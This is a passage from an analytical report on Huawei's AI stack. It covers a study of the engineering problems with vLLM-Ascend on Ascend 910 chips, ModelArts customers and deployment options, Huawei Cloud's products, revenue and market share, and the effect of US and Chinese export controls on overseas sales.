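*On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports a different experience. Yu, of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, set up two demanding services on one machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. Both used vLLM-Ascend, a plug-in that adapts the serving software vLLM to Ascend and runs on PyTorch. One service used a 300 GB DeepSeek model to grade the answers of twenty other language models on safety and values. The other used a 540 GB model to answer questions about images.

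Yu had to make 12 changes to the plug-in's source code before both models would start and answer correctly. The study sorts the problems into eight classes, including missing features, weak diagnostics and poor scaling. Some of the faults were nasty:

- Some bugs appeared only with the first real request, after a start-up that had looked healthy.
- When Yu split the image model into two consecutive stages, the plug-in merged data that should have stayed separate. The answers were wrong, but there was no error message.
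- Under sustained load, operations on the chip sometimes tried to use invalid memory addresses, which killed the service. Yu added a program that checked it every 30 seconds and restarted it if necessary.
- Several features meant to increase speed had to stay off because they caused errors or instability.

Throughput on the grading service peaked at about four simultaneous streams. At six, dozens of requests queued and each stream ran at about a fifth of its earlier speed. Yu did get both services working. The image model scored 57.8% on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with pictures, and matched or exceeded its results in the original software.

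The study covers one machine and one line of plug-in versions, and Yu deliberately chose difficult models. A simpler model might well give much less trouble. The study did not test speed on GPUs, and it used neither MindSpore nor ModelArts. The xDeepServe team's 60 requests per die suggest that the low ceiling came mainly from Yu's software and settings, not from a general limit of Ascend chips, although Huawei's engineers could write their own serving system.

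The study's findings mostly concern the cost of independence from foreign chips, and Yu concludes that engineering work, more than hardware, dominates the total. The findings are not an argument for MindSpore. A MindSpore user could avoid vLLM-Ascend, where many of the bugs were, but the invalid memory addresses arose in compiled operations at the level of CANN, which MindSpore also uses.

Independence from foreign frameworks is less urgent than independence from foreign chips, because a government can stop a shipment of chips but cannot easily take back open-source code that people have already downloaded. Relying on PyTorch does leave its development to others and create ongoing work. Huawei has to keep its adapter up to date, and users like Yu have to patch and retest with each new version of the plug-in. MindSpore frees Huawei from following PyTorch, but customers have to rewrite their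 models and do without some familiar operations. For a team with a working PyTorch model, the speed gains measured so far are too small to justify switching, except perhaps in special cases such as graph networks.

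## Who uses ModelArts, and what does it do for Huawei Cloud's business?

Huawei names many cloud customers, from airlines to research institutes, but none of the main customer totals it gave in 2025 and 2026 counts ModelArts users. In its customer stories, Huawei usually names a model or a chip system but not the framework. Huawei Cloud uses ModelArts mainly to make the Ascend chips it rents out usable, and so to earn recurring revenue from them. The cloud business is small, bringing in less than 4% of Huawei's sales to outside customers in 2025.

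### Where the platform runs

Customers use ModelArts through Huawei's public cloud, private installations, city-backed computing centres and partner clouds. Whoever owns the machines pays for idle chips and has the most control over the data.

On the public cloud, customers rent machines that Huawei runs. According to Huawei's annual report, *2025 年年度报告*, the cloud had 34 regions and 101 availability zones (groups of data centres that can fail independently) at the end of 2025. The public cloud version of ModelArts is the one with preset images for both MindSpore and PyTorch on Ascend chips.

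In China Daily's *Huawei Cloud champions public cloud as key to AI* (2026), Peter Zhou (Zhou Yuefeng), Huawei Cloud's chief executive, uses "public cloud" broadly to include clouds reserved for a government and clouds shared by an alliance of companies. A public body with its own separate cloud could therefore appear in public-cloud figures. Zhou argues that sharing gives small companies and research institutes access to advanced computing. According to the Chinese news site 环球网 (2026), he also argues that AI models now change weekly and that renting keeps companies up to date. The Chinese government's 2026 work report was the first to call explicitly for support for public cloud, according to the same article.

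Huawei Cloud Stack is for organisations that want Huawei's cloud software in their own data centre, normally on machines they own. In June 2026 Huawei said it had more than 5,500 hybrid-cloud customers but didn't say how many had ModelArts, Ascend chips or MindSpore. Many probably have none of them. The African bank Absa, for instance, chose a private Huawei cloud and moved more than 5,000 databases.

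Chinese cities have backed AI computing centres that provide Ascend computing to local companies and universities. A local government, or a company it backs, usually owns the machines. The Hangzhou centre offers ModelArts, mainly through its programming interface, according to hz-aicc's *资料汇总*, a list of resources for developers that does not name the centre's owner. The list links to model collections for both MindSpore and PyTorch, but its only link labelled as a large-model library is to MindFormers, which runs on MindSpore. MindSpore is therefore more prominent in the list than among Huawei Cloud's own images for large models. The list may be out of date, since it links to the manual for CANN 7.0 and Huawei Cloud had reached CANN 8.5.2 by April 2026.

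T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, offers ModelArts on its Open Telekom Cloud. T-Systems runs that cloud itself, so customers contract with a German company for a platform that Huawei designed. The table of training engines in T-Systems' manual has a column for supported CUDA versions, which suggests that the service uses Nvidia chips. It is unclear whether T-Systems also offers Ascend or MindSpore.

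### Customers and a ministry's list

Huawei Cloud's ModelArts product page lists government, finance, mining, railways and healthcare among the platform's uses. Named customers are harder to connect to ModelArts, but Huawei Cloud's *Fostering the Fertile Ground for Compute, Empowering AI Pioneers for Industries* (2025) includes three of the better-documented ones.

Qihoo 360, a Chinese security and search company, has the clearest link to ModelArts. Its Nano Search product used Huawei Cloud's CloudMatrix384 token service to process tens of thousands of content-generation requests a day. Huawei sells the output of hosted models through this service, so it very probably belongs to MaaS, which was still part of ModelArts at the time. Huawei's engineers use PyTorch to run MaaS, so the framework was probably PyTorch. Even 90,000 requests a day would average about one a second, a light load for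 hardware of that size.

The Chinese Academy of Agricultural Sciences, a public research body, built a model for agricultural discovery on two of Huawei's Pangu models, using agricultural texts and tens of billions of biological data entries. Huawei Cloud says this shortened the research cycle by more than half, but gives no baseline. It does not name the framework or any part of ModelArts that the academy used. Its announcement does describe ModelArts tools for this kind of work, including recommended training data mixes, settings for further training and a system for testing the result.

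China Southern Airlines, a Chinese state-controlled carrier, used a Pangu model to predict passenger numbers and average ticket prices over 18 months. Huawei Cloud reports 90% accuracy and a significant rise in operating revenue. The accuracy figure could mean that forecasts were off by 10% on average, or that nine in ten fell within some acceptable range. Huawei Cloud again doesn't name the framework or any ModelArts function.

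Public customers outside China are no better documented. Serpro, the Brazilian government's IT company, built a national government cloud with Huawei Cloud and uses AI and big data to improve public services. Huawei says in its annual report that the project increased flexibility and efficiency, but gives no figures.

In July 2026 China's industry ministry included Mofang in its list of model AI cases for 2025. Mofang is very probably ModelArts under its Chinese name, and Huawei's annual report supports this by describing ModelArts with the same Chinese phrase as the project's title. 多彩贵州网 reports that Guizhou's provincial industry department had nominated the Huawei Cloud project. Guizhou had a reason to promote it, since Huawei Cloud has one of its AI data centres there. The ministry's recognition of a supplier's project does not mean that the ministry uses the platform.

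### What Huawei Cloud sells alongside it

Huawei Cloud's 2026 range runs from raw computing power to tools for particular industries, with ModelArts in the middle:

- AI Cluster Service (AICS) rents out large clusters of Ascend chips. It belongs to a group of products called Agentic Infra, which also covers storage, scheduling and secure environments for AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out a task in several steps).
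- ModelArts trains, adapts and runs models on this kind of computing.
- MaaS sells access to models that Huawei Cloud already hosts.
- AgentArts is a platform for building and managing agents.
- The Industry AI Foundry collects models, data and agents for reuse, and sorts them into "zones" such as healthcare, manufacturing and finance.

A hospital might use only the Foundry, while a company training its own language model might use AICS and ModelArts. At the Huawei Connect conference in September 2026, Huawei Cloud added a Smart Government Zone to the Foundry. The zone covers office work, public services, city management and industrial development.

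Gibson (2026), in *Huawei is building an open agentic cloud*, reports the customer figures from that conference. They are hard to compare with earlier ones because Huawei keeps changing what it counts:

| Date | Number | What Huawei counted |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 1,805 | Customers of its AI computing service, up from 321 in 2024 |
| March 2026 | 2,600 | Companies it had helped to put AI into use |
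| September 2026 | 3,500 | Agentic Infra customers |
| September 2026 | 100 | AgentArts customers |
| September 2026 | 24 | Founding partners of the Smart Government Zone |

None of these figures is a count of ModelArts users. An Agentic Infra customer may rent chips and manage them without ModelArts, and a founding partner of the government zone may not be a government. The rise from 1,805 to 3,500 cannot be read as a growth rate, because Agentic Infra includes more products than the earlier computing service. Huawei's annual report gives "more than 1,800" computing customers for the end of 2025, almost the same as in September, so either growth had nearly stopped or Huawei reused the old figure.

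Huawei claims that the latest AICS provides more than 40 days of stable training and recovers from faults within 10 minutes. Gibson does not say how many chips were used, or whether "stable" means no interruptions or only short ones. The number of chips matters because, if every chip fails at the same rate, a job on 10,000 chips will hit faults ten times as often as a job on 1,000. A ten-minute stop on 10,000 chips wastes almost 1,700 chip-hours, plus the work done since the last checkpoint.

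Huawei's claims about speed also need care. In June, it said AICS could link more than 100,000 cards and reach 200 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), which works out at two petaflops per card. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* gives the same speed for the Ascend 950 on 4-bit numbers. The chip is half as fast on 8-bit numbers, which are more precise.

Huawei also claimed 5 million tokens a second on 1,000 cards, or 5,000 per card. That is about twice the peak of 2,400 its engineers had reported for the Ascend 910C, but in September Huawei put the improvement over its previous computing service at only 20%. The tests probably used different models or counted tokens differently.

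### Revenue and market share

Huawei reported cloud revenue of 32.2 billion yuan (about $4.6 billion) for 2025, down 3.5% from the year before. The company's total revenue was 880.9 billion yuan. Including sales to other parts of Huawei, the cloud business took in 72.1 billion yuan, so more than half of its revenue came from Huawei itself. Huawei does not publish separate revenue for ModelArts.

The Chinese cloud market was growing quickly in late 2025. Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025* puts spending for that quarter at $14.7 billion. Huawei Cloud was second with 17% of the market, Business Wire reported. Its share had been 18% in the first quarter, according to Canalys (now part of Omdia), and 16% in the third, according to Omdia. Alibaba Cloud's share rose from 33% in the first quarter to 36% in the third.

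The market-share estimates don't fit Huawei's outside revenue very well. Seventeen per cent of $14.7 billion is about 17.5 billion yuan for one quarter in mainland China alone, but Huawei's cloud sales to outside customers averaged only 8 billion yuan a quarter worldwide. With internal sales included, the average was 18 billion. Omdia may therefore be counting some of what Huawei Cloud provides to other Huawei divisions, in which case 17% overstates its success with outside customers.

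### Renting chips and selling them

Huawei rents out the hardware behind CloudMatrix384 and also sells it as the Atlas 900. CGTN (2025) reported that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of these systems for over 20 customers. These are very large buyers, with an average of roughly 15 systems each. Huawei also helps customers build whole AI data centres, and had worked on more than 130 such projects, according to Techzine's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperPoD for AI infrastructure*.

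Huawei normally records revenue from a hardware sale when the equipment reaches the customer or when installation is complete. For a complete data centre, it usually records revenue in stages as the work progresses. It charges for cloud services by period or by use, so that revenue arrives gradually. Huawei reports hardware sales separately from cloud services, in its ICT infrastructure segment, which also includes telecoms networks and storage and had revenue of 375 billion yuan in 2025. Buying Ascend servers therefore adds nothing to Huawei's cloud revenue, even if the buyer uses MindSpore.

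As an example with invented prices, suppose Huawei can sell a machine for 1 million yuan or rent it out for 30,000 yuan a month. Renting would take 34 months to bring in as much as the sale, or 67 months if customers used the machine only half the time. Huawei writes off electronic equipment over two to five years, so the half-used machine would be fully written off before its rent matched the sale price. Huawei would also have to pay for electricity and repairs while renting it out.

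In return, Huawei keeps the machine and can sell storage, hosted models and agent tools to the same customer. ModelArts helps keep the machines in use, because Huawei can rent a few chips for a few hours to customers who would never buy a server, and then rent the same chips to someone else.

In the annual report, Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's rotating chairwoman, still commits the company to hardware as its main source of profit. The cloud lets Huawei reach customers who cannot or do not want to buy that hardware.

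### The Ascend 950 outside China

On 30 November 2026, Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 cluster service to customers outside China, two months after it launched in China, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The service is the latest version of AICS. Huawei plans to make AgentArts available abroad on 30 December.

Fierce Network's *China's cloud and AI giants build a parallel tech universe* predicts that American companies will keep their lead in the United States and Europe, and that the main contests will be in the Middle East, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region. Huawei claims in its annual report to have more local cloud sites in Latin America than any other provider, and to be growing fastest there.

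US export controls complicate these sales. Huawei is on the Entity List, a US export blacklist, so companies need a licence to supply it with hardware, software or technology covered by those controls. Huawei acknowledges in its annual report that this has hurt its supplies and some of its sales. The list does not by itself stop anyone from buying Huawei's cloud services.

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security separately issued guidance warning that anyone who bought or used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips without permission risked penalties. It said Huawei had probably relied on US technology to design or make them, in breach of export rules. The same reasoning could well apply to the Ascend 950, which came out later. It is less clear how the warning applies to a cloud customer, who uses the chip remotely and never receives it. A company with American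 business would need legal advice before renting one, including on any changes since 2025.

China has proposed its own export controls. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict the deployment of certain models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so foreign customers could probably keep using MaaS. They could probably also rent time on an AICS cluster in China, but building such a cluster abroad might involve exporting restricted technology. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases, which should cover MindSpore's published code.

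### Buyers' objections and Huawei's answers

In a 2025 note, Forrester warned that Huawei's platform could be "more of a compliance headache than a cost-saving panacea" for companies that operate in places where Huawei faces restrictions, or that have to pass compliance audits there. Forrester also reported that Huawei's customers praised its prices and reliability. At the 2025 conference, Eric Xu responded to sanctions by saying that Huawei had built its own supply chain. This should reassure customers who fear that Huawei will run out of chips, but it does not change their own legal position.

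Some foreign governments and companies also fear that Beijing could demand their data, since a 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to support state intelligence work. Huawei Cloud's June 2026 products include encryption with keys that the customer holds, and confidential computing, which protects data in use. If these work as described, they would make it much harder for Huawei to read a customer's data, but the customer still has to trust Huawei's hardware and software to enforce the protection. In mid-2026, the input for an ordinary ModelArts training job still had to be stored in an unencrypted bucket.

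Lock-in is a concern because Huawei designs many of the layers itself. Forrester notes that the parts can run separately but Huawei has optimised them to work together. Huawei points to its open-source software and the outside models on its platform, and in June it announced a partner programme with more than 20 model providers. It has also released openJiuwen, an open-source edition of AgentArts that shares over 90% of its core code with the commercial edition. A customer could move agents to openJiuwen on other servers, but might lose functions found only in the commercial edition. Moving any training jobs off ModelArts would take separate work.
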